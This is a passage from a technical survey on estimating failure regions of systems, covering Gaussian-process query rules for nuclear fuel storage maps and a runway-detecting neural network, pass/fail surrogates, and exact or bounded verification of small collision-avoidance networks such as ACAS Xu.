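The straddle rule rates each candidate by its own predicted score and uncertainty. Engineers who estimate structural reliability often use similar rules. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) describes a rule by Echard and colleagues that picks the candidate with the smallest |μ(x) − λ|/σ(x). For a Gaussian process, this is the same as the misclassification rule from the cosmology study, which tends to get stuck near the boundary.

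Stepwise uncertainty reduction instead asks what each run would do for the whole map:

1. Choose a number H that measures how uncertain the map still is. A common choice is the integral of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over all settings. A setting contributes nothing if its label is certain, and at most 0.25, when p(x) = 0.5.
2. For each candidate, work out the average value H would have after a run there, weighting the possible results by how likely the surrogate thinks they are.
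3. Run the simulator at the candidate with the lowest average, update the surrogate and repeat.

The two approaches can disagree sharply. Suppose that ten settings each have a 0.5 chance of being safe, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with a setting C in the middle of them. C is probably safe, with p = 0.97. An eleventh setting, E, also has a 0.5 chance but is unrelated to the rest. Replace the integral with a sum, and assume the simulator has no noise. A run at E removes 0.25 from H, since it settles E and nothing else. For a setting with p = 0.5 whose correlation with the tested one is r, the expected contribution after the run is

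1/4 − arcsin(r²) / 2π.

With r = 0.6 this is 0.191, so a run at C removes about 0.059 at each of the ten settings and 0.029 at C itself, or 0.62 in total. If the ten are related to one another only through C, a run at any one of them would remove about 0.44. Stepwise uncertainty reduction therefore tests C, even though its label is hardly in doubt, because the exact value of k-eff there helps predict k-eff at all its neighbours. If all the settings have the same σ, the straddle rule ranks C last.

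In 2005, Bryan and colleagues considered this kind of calculation intractable. Vazquez and Piera Martínez (2006), in *Estimation of the volume of an excursion set of a Gaussian process*, made an early version manageable by approximation. In their example, they reduced the possible results of a run to 20 values and measured the uncertainty at 800 randomly drawn inputs. Later work needs a numerical approximation only for the sum over settings. Because the posterior variance is known before a run, the average over possible results at each setting reduces to a standard two-variable normal probability.

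It still takes much more computation than a straddle score. In *Fast parallel kriging-based stepwise uncertainty reduction*, Chevalier, Bect and colleagues (2014) wrote that these strategies were difficult to use in practice because they required heavy computation and proposed only one run at a time. The paper introduced versions that choose a whole batch of runs.

The method is also short-sighted. *Sequential design of computer experiments* describes it as choosing each run as if it were the last. The ideal plan would minimise the uncertainty left at the end of the budget, which might mean doing a less informative run now so that later runs can be more informative.

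### Seventy-five runs of the storage simulator

In the 2016 study, Azzimonti and colleagues needed to know the true safe set in order to measure errors. They took simulator results on a grid of 50 by 50 settings and smoothed them with a Gaussian process. By this standard, 88.16% of the space was safe. Each search began with 15 runs spread over the space and then added 20 batches of three, for a total of 75. The researchers re-estimated the kernel after every batch, and repeated the whole search from ten different sets of starting runs. They compared five strategies:

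- IMSE (integrated mean squared error) lowers the average variance of the surrogate over the whole space and ignores the safety limit.
- Targeted IMSE does the same but gives more weight to settings with a predicted k-eff near the limit.
- Strategy A minimises the expected volume of misclassified settings for a map with a cut-off of 0.5.
- Strategy B minimises the expected volume of misclassified settings for the conservative map.
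- Strategy C minimises only the expected volume of safe settings that the conservative map leaves out.

After 75 runs, the median amount of the safe set that the conservative map missed was 12% lower with strategy A than with IMSE, 25% lower with B and 27% lower with C. All five strategies improved quickly over the first 30 added runs, with B and C ahead from the start.

B and C should give similar results, because a conservative map contains almost no dangerous settings. Nearly all the misclassified volume that B tries to reduce is therefore safe volume left off the map, which is what C tries to reduce. With ten repetitions, I would not treat a gap of two percentage points as meaningful. The difference between A and the other two matters more. All three take the safety limit into account, but A chooses runs to improve a map that nobody intends to use. In a separate test on artificial functions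 of two inputs, A and targeted IMSE put most of their runs near the boundary, while B and C put more of theirs well inside the target region. A joint guarantee needs those runs because a region can be too risky to include even if each setting in it is 97% likely to be safe.

A saving of 27% is useful but modest, and the test was fairly easy. The problem had only two inputs, and smoothing ensured that the function suited a Gaussian process, as with the lake.

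The surrogate's own calculations also take time. For the plutonium powder case, Azzimonti and colleagues (2015) drew 10,000 possible maps on a grid of 80 by 80 settings, which took 466 seconds. Drawing values at only 75 well-chosen settings and interpolating the other points cut this to 48.7 seconds. Both times are short compared with a simulator that takes hours, but the standard method's running time grows with the cube of the number of grid points, so doubling the resolution in both directions multiplies it by 64.

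This shortcut can be unsafe because interpolated maps are too smooth and can miss small pockets where the function crosses the threshold. In a test with six inputs, the maps consistently underestimated the volume above the threshold, and the researchers had to correct for this. If that volume were the failure region, the uncorrected estimate would have been too optimistic.

### What more runs guarantee

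A method that always takes the best-looking next step can get stuck. In optimisation, Yarotsky constructed a function on which a popular greedy method never finds the optimum, however long it runs. *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments* (Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger, 2016) proves that stepwise uncertainty reduction avoids this problem, because the remaining uncertainty H goes to zero with probability 1 as the number of runs grows. Statisticians call this property consistency.

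The proof starts from the fact that p(x)(1 − p(x)) is the variance of a yes-or-no variable, whether x is safe. New data can't increase a variance on average, so H never rises on average, although a single surprising result can raise it. If a setting goes from p = 0.99 to p = 0.6, its contribution grows from 0.01 to 0.24. Since H can't fall below zero, the expected reductions must eventually shrink to zero. The strategy always picks the run with the largest expected reduction, so in the limit no run is expected to reduce H. Bect and colleagues then showed that this is only possible if no uncertainty is left.

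The theorem requires the space of settings to be closed and bounded, and the functions drawn from the Gaussian process to be continuous. It also makes the same main assumptions as the lake algorithm's theorem, which concern the noise and require the true function to be a random draw from the Gaussian process used to choose the runs. The search for the best run need not be exact, as long as its error shrinks to zero.

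For maps, the paper proves consistency for two measures of uncertainty, the integral of p(x)(1 − p(x)) and the variance of the region's volume. Its worked cases do not include the measures behind strategies B and C. Stange and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Consistency of some sequential experimental design strategies for excursion set estimation*, extended both results to functions with several outputs, where the region is the set of inputs for which every output reaches its own threshold. One example is a river's plume in a fjord, which researchers had traced by measuring salinity and temperature together. A tester could use the same setup to find prompts whose replies are both harmful and persuasive.

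Consistency is a weak guarantee. Bect and colleagues point out that spreading runs evenly over the space is also consistent under very mild conditions, and their theorem does not establish how fast H shrinks. The theorem only removes the worry that stepwise uncertainty reduction might fail to converge, so the case for the method rests on experiments like the storage one.

Vazquez and Piera Martínez did derive a rate, but only for evenly spread runs and for the region's volume, not its shape. Their bound guarantees faster progress than random sampling only if the function's smoothness exceeds the number of inputs. The storage study used a Matérn kernel, a common alternative to the squared exponential that allows rougher functions. Its smoothness was 5/2, so the guarantee holds for at most two inputs.

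### Which error to bound, and at what cost

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. For fuel storage, it should bound the chance that the safe set contains even one dangerous setting. Bounding the chance for each setting separately isn't enough, because the operator may use many of them. The safe set can exclude as many safe settings as necessary to meet the bound on the whole set, and a good query rule reduces that number. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that may answer only certain questions about medicines. Parents would have to ask a pharmacist any question outside the permitted region, including some the chatbot would have answered correctly.

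The 95% is a probability under the surrogate, and Azzimonti and colleagues warn that their estimates are not necessarily conservative if the surrogate is unreliable. They recommend comparing the maps for several values of α, such as 0.99 and 0.995. This helps if the surrogate is a little overconfident everywhere, but much less if k-eff has a sudden jump that is practically impossible under the kernel, because p(x) may then be 0.9999 at a dangerous setting.

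The method also treats the kernel's length scales as known, although it estimates them from the runs. With 15 starting runs, the estimates may be far off, and the 95% figure doesn't account for this uncertainty. Averaging over many plausible kernels would better reflect it, but takes more computation. More runs may not help, because runs that are good for finding the boundary aren't necessarily good for estimating the kernel.

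The share of safe settings that a cautious map leaves out grows quickly with the number of inputs. Azzimonti and colleagues also tried their strategies on artificial functions of five inputs, with six starting runs and 120 added ones. The expected share of the reported set that was wrong had a median of 0.02%, far below the permitted 5%. But the reported set covered only about a thousandth of the true region. The length scale was a fifth of each input's range, so the space contained 3,125 boxes one length scale wide, and almost all of them had no run in them.

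## When a test only says pass or fail: an aircraft's runway detector

A k-eff of 0.949 is safe under a limit of 0.95, but close to it. Many tests of AI systems return only pass or fail, with no measure of how close the result was. An aircraft's camera software either finds the runway in an image or misses it, and a single miss doesn't show how different the approach would have had to be for the software to succeed.

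Moss and colleagues mapped the failures of a runway detector, a neural network that takes an image from a forward-facing camera and marks the corners of the runway. The researchers, from Stanford University and the aviation company Xwing, wanted evidence for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft. They generated the images with the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the glide slope (the angle of descent towards the runway) from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Any image in which the network missed the runway counted as a failure. They ran 999 simulations with a method they call Bayesian safety validation.

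### From yes-or-no results to a surface

A Gaussian process fitted directly to zeros and ones would predict some values below 0 or above 1. The usual remedy is to give every input a hidden value z, which can be any number, and to turn it into a chance of failure with an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function,

g = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A hidden value z of 0 gives a chance of 0.5, a value of 2 gives 0.88, and a value of −2 gives 0.12. The Gaussian process models z, and the edge of the failure region is the line where z = 0.

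Nobody observes z, so Moss and colleagues assign it a value based on each test result. They count a miss as slightly less than 1 and a detection as slightly more than 0, because a chance of exactly 1 or 0 would need an infinite z. If a miss counts as 0.99 and a detection as 0.01, z is 4.6 for a miss and −4.6 for a detection, and the ordinary Gaussian process formulas apply to these values. Before any test, z is 0 everywhere, so every approach has a predicted 0.5 chance of a miss. After one miss, an approach whose correlation with the tested one is 0.6 gets z = 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76, which gives a 0.94 chance of a miss.

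That 0.94 depends partly on the arbitrary choice to count a miss as 0.99. If a miss counted as 0.9, the same approach would get 0.79. Both figures are on the same side of the boundary, so the surface is better evidence of which approaches fail than of how sure a tester should be.

Pass/fail results also make the boundary slower to find. Suppose the detector reported a confidence score that fell linearly with distance, and a score below 0.5 counted as a miss. Readings of 0.9 at one mile and 0.7 at two would place the boundary at three miles. With only hits and misses, a tester would have to keep halving the interval, and would need nine runs to locate the boundary to within 0.01 miles. Before the first miss, the tester couldn't tell from the results in which direction the detector was getting worse.

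Some methods can't work without such a score. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), for example, fits its Gaussian process to a continuous measure of how close the system is to failing. If a slightly misplaced runway box counts as a miss, a yes-or-no map also can't distinguish it from a runway the network didn't detect at all. Moss and colleagues suggest that developers without a severity score start with the failures most likely to occur in operation.

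### Three query rules, one run each

To say which approaches are likely, the researchers assumed that glide slopes follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and gave more weight to short distances, where a detection matters more. Write h(x) for the resulting likelihood of approach x, g(x) for its predicted chance of failure and t for the number of the current round. In every round, three rules each pick one approach:

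1. Uncertainty exploration picks the approach with the largest σ(x) h(x)^(1/t).
2. Boundary refinement picks the one with the largest [g(x)(1 − g(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] h(x)^(1/t). The product g(1 − g) is largest at the predicted boundary.
3. Failure region sampling draws an approach at random, in proportion to h(x), from those where g(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5.

The simulator runs all three approaches, the surrogate takes in the results, and the next round begins. After 333 rounds there are 999 results.

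The exponent 1/t (which leaves out a tuning constant) makes the first two rules start with ordinary approaches and move on to less likely ones later. A glide slope of 5 degrees is about 3,000 times less likely than one of 3 degrees, so its rating is divided by 3,000 in the first round. The rating is divided by 2.2 in the tenth round and by only 1.08 in the hundredth.

The straddle rule combines uncertainty and closeness to the boundary in one formula, while this method gives each aim its own share of the runs. To check whether all three rules were necessary, Moss and colleagues tested them on an artificial function with two square failure regions, using 90 runs and five repetitions. The estimated failure rate was off by 94% with boundary refinement alone, because that rule tends to stay near the first region it finds. The error was 22% with failure region sampling alone, 4.4% with exploration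 alone and 3.6% with all three together.

Combining all three rules did not improve the map itself. Exploration alone put 97.95% of the space on the correct side of the boundary, compared with 97.77% for the combination. The third rule mainly finds likely failures and improves the estimate of the failure rate, so a tester who only wants the shape of the region could probably skip it.

### Recovering the failure rate

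The detector missed the runway in 571 of the 999 simulations. This 57% is not its failure rate, because the search targeted failures. Importance sampling is the standard correction. The tester draws inputs from a convenient distribution q instead of the operating distribution h, then multiplies each result by h(x)/q(x), so an input drawn ten times as often as it would occur in operation counts a tenth as much.

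Suppose that 1% of approaches are steep, that the detector misses the runway in half of these, and that it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 0.5%. A tester who draws 1,000 approaches at random can expect ten steep ones and five failures, with a standard error of 45% of the rate. If the tester instead makes 500 of the runs steep, about 250 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is still 250 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.5%, but the standard error falls to 4.5% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 runs to match that.

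The weights can also make the estimate less accurate. Each of the 500 other runs has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single unexpected failure among them would raise the estimate from 0.5% to 0.7%. With only 100 such runs, one failure would raise it to about 1.5%. Importance sampling therefore works badly if the surrogate is wrong about where the common failures are.

When a system always gives the same output for the same input, Moss and colleagues apply the weights to the surrogate's predictions rather than to the simulations. They lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters, label each point a failure if g(x) is at least 0.5, and divide the summed likelihood of the failing points by that of all the points. The estimated failure rate for the runway detector was 0.58%. At that rate, plain sampling would have found only about six failures in 999 runs.

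The estimate settled after a little over 400 simulations, which shows that it was stable but not that it was right. All 250,000 labels come from the surrogate, so if the surrogate has missed a pocket of failures, no amount of reweighting will bring it back. (For systems with random outcomes, the method reweights the actual results instead.)

The figure also depends heavily on h. Suppose the detector failed exactly when the glide slope was above 4.5 degrees. It would fail in 0.13% of approaches if the glide slope had a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, but in 1.6%, twelve times as many, if the standard deviation were 0.7 degrees. Moss and colleagues recommend learning h from recorded flights.

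### Errors on problems with known answers

Since nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from tests on three artificial two-input functions. One has a single failure region shaped like the detector's. The researchers compared their three rules with four ways of choosing 999 runs without looking at earlier results, and used the same Gaussian process throughout. The table shows the error in the estimated failure rate as a share of the true rate.

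| Choice of runs | One region | Two squares | Three regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latin hypercube (random but evenly spread) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread by formula) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Three query rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In the first column, the evenly spread runs produced good maps, but a good map did not guarantee an accurate failure rate. The Latin hypercube map put 99.2% of the space on the correct side of the boundary, yet the failure rate estimated from it was off by almost half, because some of its few errors lay in the small part of the region that is most likely to come up in operation. In the last column, where the failures were not especially unlikely in operation, a plain grid did nearly as well as the three rules.

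Methods that sample the real system without a surrogate did worse. On the first function, plain random sampling found no failures in 252,500 runs, while Bayesian safety validation converged after roughly 100. The conditions were favourable, with two inputs and no noise, and there were only three repetitions. Ma, Bai and colleagues (2025) later applied the same three rules to a drone's learned collision-avoidance system in *Safety assessment for airborne intelligent avoidance system based on Bayesian Optimization*. They also report better estimates of the failure boundary and failure rate than uniform or random sampling gives.

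### Looking ahead when the answer is random

The detector gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so one run is enough to show whether it fails on that approach. Many other systems, including language models, can give different answers to the same input. People are inconsistent too, and a team at Meta studied the problem in vision experiments where a participant says which side of a faint image contains a pattern. The team aimed to map the images on which the participant has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly.

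The formulas for stepwise uncertainty reduction, the method from the fuel storage study, don't work with pass-or-fail results. They require knowing before a run what the surrogate's uncertainty will be after it, which is possible for numerical scores with Gaussian noise. With pass-or-fail results, the new uncertainty depends on the result, and the distribution of the hidden value is no longer Gaussian. A program would have to refit an approximation for each possible result at each candidate, thousands of times during a search.

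Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, found a way around this. A look-ahead rule doesn't need the whole new distribution, only the new probability that each input lies in the region, and that has an exact formula. In terms of failures, we can imagine that a run fails when its hidden value plus some standard normal noise is above zero. "This run fails" and "that other input is in the region" are then both statements about two jointly normal variables. A standard function gives the probability that both are true, and dividing it by the probability that the run fails,

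Φ( μ(x) / √(1 + σ²(x)) ),

gives the updated probability for the other input. The formula is exact as long as the current hidden values are Gaussian, which is itself an approximation.

For example, suppose the region is the set of inputs that fail more than half the time, and two inputs have hidden values that each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.6. If a run at one input fails, the probability that this input is in the region rises from 0.50 to 0.75. It doesn't rise further because inputs outside the region can also fail. The probability that the other input is in the region rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

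Letham and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing runs on artificial problems with two, six and eight inputs, repeating each search 280 times. With two inputs, every rule aimed at the boundary beat evenly spread runs, and the straddle rule was among the best. With eight inputs, evenly spread runs beat the straddle rule and two look-ahead rules that accounted only for what a run would reveal about the tested input. The two most reliable rules accounted for a run's effect on the whole map. One minimises the total entropy, and the other picks the run expected to change the region's estimated volume the most. Choosing a run this way generally took less than a second. A test based on real responses to images gave the same ranking.

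The rules that did badly kept testing the edges of the space. On the problem with six inputs, one rule placed 99% of its runs near an edge, compared with 47% for evenly spread runs. A Gaussian process is always uncertain at the edges, and yes-or-no answers near the boundary are so noisy that further runs barely reduce this uncertainty. The standard deviation of a single answer there is 0.43, almost as large as the function's full range, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Much of the earlier literature did not include evenly spread runs as a comparison, and Letham and colleagues recommend that every study of this kind do so.

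Extra information can make up for some of the noise. In *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fit one hidden surface to several kinds of data at once, such as yes-or-no answers, confidence ratings and values known in advance. In their experiments, adding known values sped up the mapping of regions. A tester with severity scores for only some runs could presumably combine them with pass/fail results in the same way.

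### A boundary for self-driving software

When only one parameter varies, testers can fit the S-shaped curve directly, without a Gaussian process. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) did this in *Beyond Infraction Scores* for seven driving systems in the simulator CARLA. In one scenario, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. Each system drove every width three times, because crashes in CARLA can turn out differently even with identical settings. Bulat and colleagues fitted one curve for the chance that the system attempts the gap and another for the chance that it gets through without contact, and marked where each curve crosses one half.

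A system called TFv6 attempted gaps wider than about 2.82 metres and passed cleanly through those wider than about 2.84, so it mostly avoided gaps it couldn't pass cleanly. SimLingo attempted every width, including the fully closed one, but passed cleanly only above 3.38 metres. CARLA's usual driving score doesn't show this difference. SimLingo had the highest average score of all on the blocked widths, because the score rewards progress along the route even when the car pushes through an obstacle.

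The boundaries are rough, as expected with 36 runs per system. The 95% interval for TFv6's first boundary runs from 2.59 to 3.06 metres. The boundaries also depend on factors other than gap width. When street barriers and a vending machine formed the gap instead of parked cars, SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, almost a metre less than with the cars. A map drawn from either scenario alone would therefore mislead anyone who applied it to gaps in general.

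### Why the runway map was feasible

The runway study had only two physical parameters, and similar values produce similar images. For example, a glide slope of 3.0 degrees produces nearly the same image as one of 3.1, so a result at one is good evidence about the other. X-Plane can also simulate any approach, including ones too dangerous to fly, and no person or language model has to judge how harmful a miss is.

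Real landings vary in more ways. Moss and colleagues list roll angle, time of day, weather and the choice of airport as possible additions, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses six parameters to describe a realistic approach even in clear daylight. A fine grid over six parameters would be far too large, so calculating the failure rate from the map would need a different method. More parameters also tend to require more simulations. *ROBOGATE* (2026) used 30,000 simulations to map the failures of two robot arms over eight parameters, with a third of the simulations concentrated where the arms succeeded 30% to 70% of the time.

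When a test has too many inputs, testers stop trying to estimate the whole failure region and collect individual failures instead. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added errors to a self-driving truck's perception of a nearby vehicle at every moment of a manoeuvre, so their test had a very large number of inputs. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary simulations. A search trained to cause crashes succeeded in about 95% of 300 attempts, but the crashes it found tended to follow a similar pattern.

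A map made in a simulator also describes the detector's behaviour on simulated images, and it may behave differently on real ones. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision system's failures on real driving images with those on a synthetic copy of the same scenes. The correlation between the synthetic scores and the predicted real ones was only about 0.5. Combining the synthetic results with a limited number of real tests still raised the share of real failures that the surrogate recognised from 18% to 49%.

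Moss and colleagues similarly propose flying a representative selection of the runway detector's mapped approaches and comparing the results with the simulator's. Unsafe approaches would have to be left out, so the parts of the failure region outside normal flight would still be known only from simulation.

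## Computing the region exactly: a small collision-avoidance network

The methods so far get information about a model only by running it, and most use a surrogate to estimate its scores on untested inputs. A tester who has the weights of a small network can instead use them to calculate its failure region, without assuming that similar inputs get similar scores.

Much of this work uses ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the system originally read its advice from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.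 Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five actions ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the lowest score marks the best action.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. Later studies mostly use property 2, which concerns a slow intruder at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away from a fast aircraft. For inputs in this range, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, which marks the worst action. The failure region is the set of inputs in this range for which "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as each of the other four actions.

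### Cutting the input space into pieces

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z), a function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise, and in either state its output is a linear function of its inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, which both run from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units,

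a = max(0, x + y − 1) and b = max(0, x − y),

and its score is f = a + b. Inputs with f ≥ 0.5 are failures. The first unit switches on along one diagonal of the square and the second along the other, so the diagonals cut the square into four triangles. Within each triangle the score has a single linear formula.

| Unit a | Unit b | Score | Failing part | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 0 | none | 0 |
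| on | off | x + y − 1 | x + y ≥ 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| off | on | x − y | x − y ≥ 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| on | on | 2x − 1 | x ≥ 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The three failing parts form one polygon with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). It covers 31.25% of the square and was found without running any tests.

Deeper networks work the same way. Once we know which units in the first layer are on, the input to each unit in the second layer is a linear function of x and y, so that unit cuts the piece along another straight line. With more inputs, the pieces are polytopes, the higher-dimensional version of polygons. A property made of linear inequalities cuts each piece again, so the failure region is a finite union of polytopes.

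The number of polytopes can be enormous. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, point out that each unit can split a set in two, which gives up to 2ⁿ sets for n units. For 300 units that is about 10⁹⁰. Having few inputs helps a great deal, because 300 flat cuts through a five-dimensional space make at most about 20 billion pieces. (This figure is for a single layer.)

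In practice, the numbers are much smaller. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) divided the input range of property 2 into polytopes for all 45 networks, keeping track of every polytope's corners, edges and faces. This produced between 39,810 and 1,295,596 pieces per network and took between 82 seconds and 39 minutes per network on eight processors. In one network, the inputs that violate property 2 form a union of 104 polytopes. The same method handled a network with 3,822 units but only three inputs in just under four hours.

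Even these results depend on rounding. Katz and colleagues reported violations of property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but the 2020 calculation finds them in 34 of the same 36. Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, looks for one violating input at a time and uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which they acknowledge does not guarantee a correct answer. In the 2020 study, the program reported a violating input for another of the 45 networks, but that input did not violate the property.

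Yang and colleagues repaired networks by computing their exact unsafe regions, adding corrected examples from those regions to the training data, and retraining. They repeated this until no unsafe regions were left. They tried the method on networks from a system related to ACAS Xu and from a simulated rocket lander, and it worked on all of them with little loss of performance.

### Counting the failing inputs

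Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, ask how many inputs fail. Let P be a condition that picks out the inputs of interest, N the network and Q a condition that describes a bad output. The problem is to find the size of the set

{x : P(x) and Q(N(x))}.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set is finite even when the inputs represent continuous quantities. The violation rate is the size of this set divided by the number of inputs that satisfy P, which equals the failure rate when all inputs that satisfy P are equally likely.

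Katz and colleagues had already proved that deciding whether even one failing input exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network that has a failing input exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues use the same construction to match failing inputs one to one with satisfying choices. A fast way to count failing inputs would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula. This makes counting failing inputs #P-complete, or as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. Both results are about the worst case, so the problem may still be easy for a particular network.

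Their exact counter uses a verifier, a program such as Reluplex, to check whether a box of inputs contains any failures and whether it contains any safe inputs. If the box contains both, the counter halves it and checks each half. In the example above, a cut at x = 0.5 leaves a left half that is safe except at two corner points. A cut at x = 0.75 then separates a strip that fails everywhere. Between the two cuts, the edges of the failing polygon are slanted, so the counter keeps halving until it reaches the limit of precision.

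This took more than three hours on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours, and it also timed out on ACAS Xu. The halving causes the delay, since the polytope-based method handled the same networks and property in under 40 minutes each.

Marzari and colleagues also propose an approximate counter, CountingProVe:

1. Sample some failing inputs and cut the space at their median along one input, so that each side has about half of the failures.
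2. Toss a coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the exact counter can finish the remaining part in a fraction of a second.
4. Estimate the violation rate as 2^(s−β) · v · w, where s is the number of cuts, v is the failing share of the remaining part, w is that part's share of the whole space, and β is a small safety margin.

The estimate without β is right on average even if the cuts are bad. Suppose the program cuts the example square at y = 0.25. The failing area is 0.094 below the cut and 0.219 above it. Doubling gives an estimate of 0.1875 or 0.4375, depending on the coin, and the average is the true 0.3125. The margin lowers this average by a factor of 2^β. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, a single estimate is then too high with a probability of at most 2^(−β). The program makes t estimates and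 keeps the lowest, which is too high only if all of them are. It is therefore a correct lower bound with a probability of at least

1 − 2^(−βt).

The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives 99.2%. Running the program on the safe inputs gives an upper bound in the same way. (If each bound holds with 99.2% probability, both hold together with at least 98.4%.)

For one ACAS Xu network, N2,7, the violation rate was bounded between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. For another, N2,1, the bounds were 0.45% and 5.01%, so the upper bound is about eleven times the lower one. Keeping the lowest of 350 estimates strengthens the guarantee but widens the interval.

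### Listing safe boxes

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a method for finding where the failures are, which a violation rate doesn't show. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all fail, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

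If a share R of a box is safe, the chance that n random inputs from it are all safe is Rⁿ. For R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, that is about 2 in 100 million. The researchers can therefore say, with 99.9% confidence for all boxes together, that at least 99.5% of every box they label safe is safe. This confidence statement doesn't depend on a kernel, unlike those for the nuclear fuel maps.

The two studies give four results for network N2,1 and property 2:

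| Method | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact counter | none | stopped after 24 hours |
| CountingProVe | 0.45% to 5.01% fails | 246 minutes |
| ε-ProVe | 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% | 26.9 seconds |
| One million random inputs | 0.75% fails | 0.6 seconds |

Random sampling is the best choice here for estimating the failure rate alone, because its standard error is less than 0.01 percentage points. An exact calculation is worth the effort when failures are so rare that a million samples may miss them, or when someone needs to know where the failures are.

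The boxes show where the network fails, but only roughly. The safe boxes leave out 2.53% of the input space, more than three times the share that fails. A box labeled "safe" can also contain failing inputs, because the guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each safe box to fail. Across all the safe boxes, that could total 0.49% of the whole space, or about two thirds of all the failing inputs. The true share is probably much smaller, because a box in which just 0.1% of inputs fail would pass the test only about 3% of the time.

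### Bounds from inside and outside

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes guaranteed bounds on the region rather than the exact region. For any set of outputs, it finds an inner set of inputs that all lead to those outputs and an outer set that contains every input that does. If the outputs are failures, the true failure region contains the inner set and lies within the outer set.

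The program replaces each undecided unit with a pair of straight lines, one below max(0, z) and one above it. If z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower one can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. Adding these lines up through the network gives linear bounds on the output. In the example network, z runs from −1 to 1 for both units, and with α = 1 the bounds are

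2x − 1 ≤ f ≤ x + 0.5.

The lower bound proves that every input with x ≥ 0.75 fails, and these inputs make up 80% of the failure region. The upper bound excludes no inputs, because x + 0.5 is at least 0.5 everywhere. If the program splits the square in half at x = 0.5 and recalculates the lines, the outer set shrinks to x ≥ 0.25. Further splits tighten both sets, and the results are valid whenever the user stops.

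On nine networks for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending, an earlier exact method needed an average of 6,363 seconds and 131 polytopes to describe the region. PREMAP took 11 seconds to find 15 polytopes that lie inside the region and cover 91% of it. It took one second to find a single polytope that contains the whole region and is 4% larger. On a controller with two hidden layers of 256 units, which was too large for the exact method, PREMAP took about ten minutes to cover 75% of the region from inside.

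Zhang and colleagues also tried a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and six layers of 100 units. They mapped only variants of a given image. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the inner set covered 75% of the correctly classified variants after six minutes. When a patch of 8 by 7 pixels could change arbitrarily, the inner set covered only 21% after eleven minutes.

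### From 300 units to a language model

The networks in these studies have at most a few thousand units, while a large language model has billions of weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Language models are also harder to analyze because their attention layers multiply internal values by one another, so fixing which units are on no longer makes the output linear in the input. Straight-line bounds can still enclose such operations, but Yang and colleagues warn that the approximation error accumulates through a network and can make the bounds too loose to be useful.

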